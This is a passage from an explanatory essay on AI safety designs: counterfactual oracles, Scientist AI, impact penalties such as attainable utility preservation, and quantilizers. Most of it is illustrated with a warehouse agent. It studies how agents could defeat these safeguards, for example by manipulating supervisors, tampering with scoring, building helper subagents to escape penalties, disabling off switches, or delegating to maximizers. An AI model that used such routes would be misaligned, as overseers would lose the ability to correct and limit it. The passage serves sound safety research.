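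Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. For example, it might name which of five carriers will be most punctual next week, and earn 1 if that carrier comes first, 0.75 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. A carrier's name is unlikely to manipulate anyone. The answer could still be self-fulfilling if the supervisor gives the named carrier the easiest loads, so this design suits questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. It can also handle some questions whose answers are hard to score. The supervisor could try the oracle's choice of shelf layout in one aisle and a random layout in another, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

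### Random training examples

Wei Dai observed in 2019, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, that the erasure procedure is equivalent to a familiar training method. Each erased round is a training example, and the shipping record is its label. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, and the rounds it learns from are chosen at random. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme, proposed earlier by Christiano, that labels a random subset of the cases a system handles, chosen after it has acted. Because the system can't tell in advance which cases will be labeled, it can't behave well only on those.

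This protects against frequent faults better than rare ones. If an oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in 1,000, about two of its 2,000 answers will be disastrous, but there is only a 2 percent chance that any of the 20 scored answers will be. Partly for this kind of reason, Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the design safe.

### Ways around the erasure

The design works only if the oracle maximizes its score for the current round alone. Suppose an exaggerated warning would lower its score by 1 if erased. If read, the warning would persuade the supervisor to adopt a simpler schedule, which would raise each of the next 20 scores by 0.1. For an oracle that maximizes its total score across rounds, this manipulation has an expected loss of only 0.01, because so few answers are scored, and an expected gain of 1.98.

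Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle that cares only about the current round. Dai expected gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network, to remove any concern for later rounds if it lowered the current score. Another commenter thought that an agent whose actions affect later rounds might naturally plan past an artificial boundary between them.

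The procedure can also fail when there are several oracles. If forty warehouses each have an oracle and one warehouse erases its oracle's answer, people still read the other 39. When those 39 predict that a carrier will collapse, customers leave and the carrier collapses, so the oracle whose answer was erased learns that predicting collapse earns a high score. The owners could prevent this by using one random device to erase all the answers at once. Similarly, two low-bandwidth oracles that each supply half of a long answer could together compose a dangerous message, unless someone can score the first half before asking for the second.

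An oracle might also influence whether the device erases its answer. Under the squared-error rule, an erased forecast loses 2,500 points on average and a forecast that people read loses nothing, so the oracle would prefer people to read it. Adding 10,000 points to the score of each erased forecast would make the oracle prefer erasure instead. The programmers therefore need a device that the oracle can neither affect nor predict.

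Alex Turner also worried that the oracle might tamper with the scoring system, since it is a physical machine. Dai had thought this was impossible because scoring is a simple comparison of two numbers, but he came to doubt this. As with BoMAI, programmers can't tell from good behavior in training whether the oracle cares about its true error or the recorded one. Even an oracle that cares about its true error might try to change the shipments to match its forecast. Dai concluded that programmers would need an oracle that acts as if it couldn't influence the outcome even when it could, which is an unnatural kind of agent.

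Finally, a correct answer can do harm without any manipulation. Suppose the oracle correctly predicts that a supplier has a 30 percent chance of going bankrupt if nobody reads the forecast. If the supplier's creditors read it, they may all demand payment at once and bankrupt the supplier. The reward does not discourage the oracle from giving this answer.

### An oracle with curiosity and a memory

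Programmers could easily add the erasure rule to a brain-like agent's reward function, because code can read the signals from the random device and the parcel scanner. But the reward function would also contain other drives. Suppose a perfect forecast scores 10, or 0.1 on average at a 1 percent erasure rate, and curiosity adds 0.5 whenever the agent gets an interesting new data source. An answer that persuades the supervisor to connect such a source is then worth about five times as much as a perfect forecast, and it works only if the supervisor reads it. The programmers can't simply limit curiosity rewards to erased rounds, because the agent needs them while it is thinking, before the device determines whether the answer will be erased. If they switch curiosity off later, the critic may still value whatever the agent learned to seek because of it.

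Memory is another problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network learned only from erased rounds, but a brain-like agent's world model learns from everything it observes, including how the supervisor reacts to each answer. The agent would learn how to manipulate the supervisor even if it never earned a reward for doing so. The programmers could restore a saved copy before every question, but they would lose the benefit of continual learning, and the copy would still have whatever desires it had when they saved it.

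Thinking is also a kind of action for such an agent. To predict shipments, it has to choose to check the holiday calendar or recall last December. A good score reinforces the thoughts that led to it, which could include "get more computing time" or "find out how the scoring works". The agent might pursue either goal through the supervisor, so scoring only the output doesn't guarantee that the system will only answer questions.

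In the 2021 variant, the planner plans as if nobody will read the answer, so the supervisor would not lose any forecasts to erasure. However, the code would have to identify which of the world model's unlabeled concepts represents "someone reads my answer".

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most active descendant of the oracle idea is Scientist AI, the main project of the nonprofit LawZero. It is meant to be a predictor that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). He and colleagues had already described Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which likens the design to Armstrong's oracles. One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

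The training data separates claims from facts. If a supplier writes that the pallets have shipped, the data records only that the supplier wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether they have shipped. It is trained to give the probability that follows from a fixed dataset and a broad set of initial assumptions. No training signal depends on what happens after the predictor releases an answer, a property that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls *consequence invariance*. Developers also must not choose between versions of the predictor based on their results in use. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which learns from a few of its live answers, this predictor learns from none during a training run.

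It also handles self-fulfilling predictions differently. Ordinary code outside the predictor queries it for the outcome that would follow if the system announced a given number. In the company example, the predicted outcome is 7.8 if the system announces 6 and 10.5 if it announces 10.5, so the code can release 10.5, which stays correct when people read it. If several forecasts would each come true, the code chooses among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is an open problem.

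A guardrail is meant to block answers that are correct but harmful. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm twice, once assuming the system releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. The outer code then compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An answer that raises the probability from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.7 to the log-odds, so a limit of 0.5 would block it. But 20 answers that each add 0.1 would all pass, and together they could raise the probability from 1 to about 7 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check such cumulative effects separately.

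#### How strong the safety case is

A predictor could still acquire hidden goals by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

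Nobody can compute either number directly. The case for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes may be far from independent, since a single learned habit of underrating slow harms could cause all 10,000. Red-teaming could show that R is too large, but failing to find dangerous predictors wouldn't show that R is small. The proof also covers only one predictor, so it doesn't solve the problem of several oracles influencing one another.

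#### Whether it can do without agency

Scientist AI avoids two of the brain-like oracle's problems by keeping no memory between questions and having no curiosity drive. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. But something still has to choose which ideas to consider, and Fornasiere and colleagues use a generator to do this. They accept that it may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and rely on the neutral estimator to reject them. A capable generator might find arguments that exploit the estimator's mistakes, much as a planner can exploit a learned rater.

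People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that in the short term a predictor could improve the monitors companies already place around those agents. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls. The 2026 safety case sets out requirements rather than a finished algorithm, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

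In the warehouse, such a predictor could estimate the risk of each action before the brain-like agent took it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If general intelligence depends on curiosity and on learning which thoughts are worth having, a predictor built without them may not be capable enough.

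## Penalizing side effects

A guardrail like the one in Scientist AI can block only the harms that its developers specify. The warehouse programmers could specify broken items and late trucks, but no one would think to list every way their agent could do damage, such as blocking a fire exit or bankrupting a small supplier. An *impact penalty* is meant to cover the unlisted harms by deducting reward when the agent changes the world more than its task needs.

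Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such an agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's ordinary goal, R measures the agent's impact, and μ determines how heavily that impact counts. The goal u has an upper limit but R has none, so that a huge gain can't outweigh a huge impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the agent was never switched on. Since anything the agent does moves some atoms, they look only at coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. For every combination of such facts, the agent estimates the probability with itself on and with itself off, and R is the largest difference between the two. They hope that with billions of well-chosen facts, an agent couldn't gain much power without disturbing some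 of them. Effects that nobody could have predicted don't count, so an agent's impact is still low if the breakfast it cooks for a fickle voter happens to decide an election.

An agent with no impact would be useless. Programmers could start with a very large μ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something helpful. But the first setting at which it acts might already be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing a big task between agents. In their example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and counts giving the right number as low impact. Together, they deflect the asteroid. Forty low-impact warehouse agents could do serious damage together in the same way.

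### Measuring lost options

Later researchers measured impact by what the agent could still bring about. On this view, breaking a vase matters because no later action can restore it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the reward at each step, where β is a weight and

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

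S is the set of possible states, c is the current state, and b is a *baseline* state. The function reach(x, y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The *relative reachability* penalty, d, is the average loss of reachability across all states. A simpler measure, based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

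Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize this idea as *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could earn toward auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The divisor makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also penalizes acquiring power.

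The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the programmers care about, because very different goals often depend on the same things, such as a working conveyor or a floor without spilled paint. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which the programmers can specify later.

Suppose a robot can take a short route that breaks a vase, for a reward of 1.0, or a long route that breaks nothing, for 0.9. Breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of the only auxiliary goal by 0.8, and the divisor is 1. With λ at 0.5, the short route scores 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the robot takes the long one. If λ were below 0.125, it would break the vase. If there were no long route, the robot would break the vase even with λ at 0.5, because staying put scores 0. It would stay put only if λ were above 1.25. Programmers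 who want the robot to spare the vase where possible, but to do the job regardless, can choose any λ between 0.125 and 1.25.

### Compared with what?

If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent is penalized for every change since it was switched on, including changes people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating is irreversible, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt before it reached the customer. A warehouse agent with this baseline might stop trucks from leaving because their cargo was on the shelves when the agent was switched on.

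The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent lets the customer eat, but it can have a reason to undo the good it has done. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as impact at every later step. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

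Turner and colleagues introduced *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once and has no reason to reverse it. But this comparison fails to penalize delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing at that step. The remedy is to predict what would happen over several steps after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results.

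Stepwise inaction also works badly where doing nothing would be disastrous. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. The penalty therefore ignores any coffee the agent spills in the car, since a crash would spill it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. A warehouse agent with thirty robots in motion has a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but a default that suits every task is hard to define.

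### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for the unsafe behavior to 1 for the best possible. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but one using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty in these two tests. The penalties helped in a third test, where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure scored close to 1 with every baseline.

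Turner and colleagues compared several versions of AUP in five grids, each with a different side effect for the agent to avoid.

| Agent | Avoids wedging a crate in a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off switch working | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
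| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, penalizing only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The version that penalizes only losses disables its off switch because staying on increases what it can achieve. The version without a world model also disables the switch, because it compares acting with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can attain 250. If it does nothing now, it can still attain 249 by disabling the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. An agent with a world model can predict that it will be shut down if it stays idle, which makes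 the difference 250.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough to get good results in the crate test. The planning agents had perfect models of their grids, and Krakovna and colleagues likewise used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test that Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. Disturbing the green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward, and SafeLife measures side effects by the damage to these green patterns. A single careless move can set off changes that spread across the board.

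Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels where the agent had to build patterns, this cut the damage from 35 to 21 percent of the maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 48 to 42 percent. In levels with "spawners" that keep producing new cells at random, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners to stop the changes. When the task in these levels was to remove patterns, disturbance of the randomly generated cells rose from 9 to 91 percent of the maximum.

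*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used AUP with a single auxiliary goal. An agent moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The number means nothing to a person, but the auxiliary goal was to make it large. A second network learned to estimate how well the agent could pursue this goal, and the penalty was calculated from those estimates.

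| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in an easy static level | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns in an easy static level | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers had expected to need more auxiliary goals, but four or eight worked poorly, and they couldn't explain why. In the static levels with more green cells, agents trained with the simple starting-state penalty did less damage than AUP agents but earned less reward. In the levels with spawners, they usually earned no reward. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

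#### Adjusting the weight automatically

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP's penalty for language-model agents and let experience set its weight. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action. After each step, the weight changes according to

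new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of violations that the designer will tolerate. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.15, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.085, and a step without one lowers it by 0.015.

The method was tested on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which people have labeled actions such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. A stricter target of 5 percent reduced violations to 6.2 percent, but the average reward fell from 54 to about 40. The method also kept violations near its targets in a coding test.

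This solves part of the problem with Armstrong and Levinstein's dial, because nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. But the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

### The subagent loophole

Armstrong later found a way for an agent to escape many of these penalties. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that can assemble a second robot from parts. Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so an agent that does nothing is never penalized. The robot can therefore build a helper and then stand still forever while the helper does the work. Building the helper could still incur a penalty, but the robot can avoid this by programming the helper to wait two turns before moving. Throughout construction, the robot could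 still reach its auxiliary goal as quickly as before, so the penalty stays at zero.

Predicting further ahead helps somewhat. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a reader pointed out that a comparison over a longer period would include what the helper does while the agent stands idle. Designers could then choose auxiliary goals that any active helper would affect. Armstrong replied that this stops the helper from pressing a forbidden button but not from gaining the power to press it. The agent also incurs a penalty only when it creates the helper, and creating a carefully programmed one might incur a smaller penalty than any other useful plan.

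The inaction baseline has a related gap when the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do. A helper standing next to the forbidden button adds no penalty as long as the agent can't order the helper to press it. The agent escapes the penalty by giving up some control, which it can do even without a helper. For example, a robot that locks its own steering can drive past the button without penalty because it can no longer turn toward it.

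Penalties based on facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, don't have this gap if they use the inaction baseline, because they count changes no matter who makes them. But with that baseline, the agent again has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The choice matters for a warehouse agent because it could start a copy of itself on a rented server, or give a contractor fixed instructions and then stop answering calls.

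### When the agent supplies the comparison

A brain-like agent's world model could predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, so the programmers wouldn't need a perfect simulator. Wainwright and Eckersley suggested in 2019 that agents with learned models, such as MuZero, might estimate side effects better. The programmers could put the penalty in the reward function and define auxiliary goals with signals the code can already read, such as battery charge or the weight on each shelf, so they wouldn't have to find the concept of harm among the model's unlabeled entries. They would also need to train a predictor for each goal to estimate how well the agent could do if it pursued that goal, which is harder than predicting what it will actually do.

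This penalty also doesn't depend on anyone noticing the damage. If a robot smashes glassware in aisle 9, where there is no camera, the agent still knows it can't ship those glasses. Its estimates for the auxiliary goals that depend on them fall, and the penalty applies.

But an agent isn't penalized for pouring away a cleaning fluid if its model doesn't predict that the fluid will corrode the drains. Random errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent forecasts next week's shipments with and without some harmless action, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 parcels. The two forecasts will differ by about 56 parcels on average, even though the action changes nothing. AUP would penalize that difference, so a noisy model makes the agent passive. The programmers could reduce the noise by using the same imagined events in both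 forecasts.

The penalty also depends on how the model divides up the world. Suppose a crate holds twelve glasses, the agent can't repair any of them, and travel time doesn't matter. If the model treats the crate as one item that is either whole or broken, smashing it puts half of all states out of reach, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. If the model tracks each glass separately, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one glass and 0.9998 for smashing all twelve. The agent could learn to tell the glasses apart while it works, and the penalty for the same accident would then double even though no programmer chose that. AUP is also sensitive to representation. In SafeLife, when Turner and colleagues replaced the learned one-number summary with a random combination of pixel values, the penalty reduced side effects only slightly in three of the four tasks.

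A brain-like agent could also learn to avoid finding out about side effects. If thinking "this will flood the basement" brings an immediate penalty, the agent may learn to drop such thoughts before completing them. Armstrong and Levinstein saw a similar danger in letting the AI calculate R from its own probability estimates, because the AI might change how it makes those estimates.

The critic has to learn from the penalty as well, and Turner and colleagues note that AUP doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training. This limitation always applies to an agent that never stops learning.

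### Byrnes's objections

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes rejects impact penalties as a test for manipulation because even stating a plain fact can have a high impact. If the warehouse agent reports that a carrier is close to bankruptcy, the supervisor may cancel a large contract. Saying nothing would have much less impact, so a strong penalty would favor silence.

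The best reply is Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to exempt the agent's message from the penalty. They would compare only worlds in which people receive the same message, whether the AI wrote it or a random device happened to produce it. The agent could then report the bankruptcy freely but would still be penalized for any other change it made. They acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous, so the programmers would need another safeguard against manipulation. The exemption suits an oracle better than a warehouse agent, which orders stock and directs staff by sending messages. If all those messages were exempt, the penalty would cover little of what the agent does.

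A narrower exemption covers only a result the programmers want. Suppose the agent recommends one of five carriers, and the supervisor later announces that the chosen carrier was the most punctual. A random choice would have led to the same announcement one time in five. The agent must keep the rest of the world close to what it would have been after a lucky guess, so it can improve the odds of a good choice but is not free to make sweeping changes.

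Byrnes's other objection is that AUP assumes agents are free to choose, when their decisions have causes like everything else. This seems answerable as a criticism of the formula, which requires only a list of actions and a model of their consequences. A chess program similarly compares moves it will never make, without needing free will.

The objection is stronger when the penalty has to cover someone other than the agent. Armstrong runs into this when he tries to count what a helper could do. A helper with a fixed program passes the red button just as a rolling boulder would, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. Programmers who wanted to preserve the supervisor's options would have a similar problem, because they would have to define what the supervisor could achieve by choosing differently, while the agent's reports influence those choices.

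## Quantilization with the agent's own model of human behavior

A *quantilizer* compares the agent's plan with what people would do, whereas an impact penalty compares it with doing nothing. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers for agents whose utility function leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks with no regard for whether it crashes the market.

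The designer supplies a *base distribution* γ, which might give the probability that a competent person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability in γ. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. The agent imitates the person when q is 1, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action the person might conceivably take.

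### The bound

An action that makes the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and an action that misses it gets a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

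Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds however badly the designer wrote that function. Taylor also showed that quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility of any strategy that guarantees this bound.

Suppose human-like actions in the warehouse are disastrous one time in a million. With q at 0.01, the risk is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, it is at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 1,000 in about 17 hours. The 9.5 percent figure also depends on human-like choices staying equally safe in every situation the agent gets itself into.

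Quantilizing also limits how far an agent can exploit a faulty rater. In the earlier example, where every plan deserved a 5 and the rater's errors had a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million plans scored 4.9 too high. Plans from the top 1 percent score about 2.7 too high on average, no matter how many plans the agent considers.

### Whole plans or single steps

When a disaster takes several steps, quantilizing each step can be riskier than quantilizing whole plans. Suppose the agent could ruin a customer by promising stock it doesn't have, canceling the backup supplier and then hiding the shortage. If a person would take each step one time in 100, independently, they would take all three one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 might take all three every time, if each one scores highest. An agent that samples whole plans and quantilizes once with the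 same q would do so at most one time in 10,000. Over T steps, quantilizing each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)ᵀ. This fits Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Sampling whole plans is safer than sampling each decision separately, but it achieves less. Suppose a shift contains 100 decisions, and each independently adds to the parcel count with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1 percent of whole shifts beat the human average by about 27 parcels, while choosing from the top 1 percent at every decision beats it by about 267. If the agent instead spread a total factor of 100 over 1,000 steps, it could discard only the worst 0.5 percent of its options at each step. A whole plan must also include responses to surprises, so the agent has to sample policies.

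### When quantilizing beats imitation

The bound limits how much more often the agent does something, but not how much less often. Suppose the staff sometimes stop to check the wiring, which prevents fires but earns no reward. A quantilizer may drop every plan that includes a check.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, turns this into a condition. Split the true value of an action into the reward the agent sees and an unseen part. If the unseen part is never positive and averages −k in human demonstrations, then

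true value ≥ (average seen reward under the quantilizer) − k/q

If k is 1 and q is 0.1, unseen harm could rise from 1 to 10, so the quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the seen reward by more than 9. If the unseen part has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If it has no limits, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey's companion post, *When to use quantilization*, concludes that it is still unknown whether any important real task meets the conditions.

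Carey tested the method on three games. In video pinball, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which Carey assumed the designer would not want. Quantilizers beat the reward-maximizing agent in all three games but had mixed results against plain imitation. In a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, imitating the top 1 percent of 3,835 recordings worked much better than imitating all of them. In pinball and a driving game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. Pinball had only 380 recordings, so the top 1 percent contained about four.

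### Sampling from the world model

A brain-like agent already predicts what people will do, so the programmers might not need a separate base distribution. They could write four steps into the planner:

1. Condition the world model on "a competent person is running this warehouse".
2. Sample 1,000 plans from its predictions of what that person would do.
3. Have the critic score each plan.
4. Pick one of the ten best at random.

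This keeps the bound and doesn't require computing γ. If one human plan in a million is disastrous, the sample contains 0.001 disastrous plans on average, and the agent picks each with a probability of at most one in ten, so the risk is again at most one in 10,000. The agent also only needs to predict what people do, so it doesn't have to work out which of their actions are mistakes.

#### Conditioning on a competent person

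The code first has to find "a competent person" among the world model's unlabeled concepts. Conditioning on competence could also select for harmful behavior, since the most productive managers might include those who cheat. If only one person in 100 counts as competent, competent people's plans could be disastrous up to 100 times as often as the average person's. The programmers would need separate evidence that competent people are safe.

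The condition is also false, since the agent knows that it runs the warehouse. After a few years, most of its evidence about how the warehouse operates will come from its own decisions. If those decisions influence its model of a competent person, each round of learning multiplies the bound by another 1/q. Starting from one in a million with q at 0.01, the bound rises to one in 10,000, then one in 100, and after the third round it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

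#### Telling predictions from intentions

In Byrnes's account, a prediction about the supervisor and a plan to act are both thoughts in the cortex, and past reinforcement influences which thoughts come up. An agent that values full trucks may therefore find it easy to imagine a manager who fills them. Its samples of human behavior would then be biased toward what it wants before any selection takes place.

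The programmers could check the predictions against real managers' decisions that the agent hasn't seen. That would catch common distortions but not rare ones. To be 95 percent confident that disasters occur less than once in a million decisions, the programmers would need about three million recorded decisions with no disaster. At 500 decisions a day, collecting them would take about 16 years.

#### Sampling and scoring

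A sampled plan also has to be detailed enough. "Ask the supplier for a discount" is something a person might do, but if the agent then writes the email itself, it could optimize the wording to manipulate the supplier. The bound covers only what the agent sampled, so the sample has to include the email's exact wording.

The critic's mistakes do less damage here than in an ordinary planner, because the bound holds for any scoring rule. But the critic must score plans only after sampling is finished. A brain-like agent normally drops a thought as soon as its valence turns negative, so it might never sample unattractive human plans. Programmers would have to disable this filtering during sampling without stopping the agent from thinking.

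#### Keeping to the random choice

An agent that has thought of a better plan than any in its sample has a reason to get around the rule, for example by handing the work to another system that maximizes. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That argument is weaker once people routinely delegate to AI agents. If 5 percent of competent managers would hand the warehouse to an autonomous agent, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would always choose one of those plans.

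An explicit planner does have one advantage over a trained network, because programmers could write the selection rule directly instead of having to teach it. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, a researcher behind a newer proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. A risk-averse agent still maximizes expected utility, but each additional gain adds less utility. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it prefers a certain 100 to a 5 percent chance of 10,000, because the expected utilities are 10 and 5. This approach needs no model of human behavior, but it doesn't rule out strange plans that look safe to the agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

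### When the model is unsure what people would do

The quantilizer multiplies the risk in the world model's predictions, which can be much higher than the risk from real people. Suppose no manager would ever disable the fire alarms to restart the conveyors after a power cut. An agent that has never seen a power cut may still predict a one in 1,000 chance that a manager would. With q at 0.01, the agent could disable the alarms itself 10 percent of the time.

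Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this problem in a related safeguard. Developers of language models usually penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from a base policy that imitates people. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(agent's probability / base policy's probability), over what the agent does

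If an agent always takes an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never exceeds this divergence in a single choice.

Training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but very little for assigning a small probability to things they don't do. If people never disable the alarms and the imitator assigns this a probability of 0.1 percent, its average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. An agent can therefore stay close to this imitator and still do something no person would do.

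Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator leaves such openings however much data it has. This imitator gives some initial weight to every computable theory of how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit in the theory's program. One theory describes the supervisor correctly. Another makes the same predictions until the first power cut, then predicts that the supervisor will do whatever maximizes the parcel count. Data from before the power cut can't distinguish the two, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first.

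The agent can therefore behave normally until the power cut and then maximize reward, diverging from its model of human behavior by only about 14 nats in total. A quantilizer that samples one whole plan with q = 0.01 would do this at most one time in 10,000, but one that quantilizes 1,000 separate steps could diverge by up to 4.6 nats at each step. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

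#### The silent teacher

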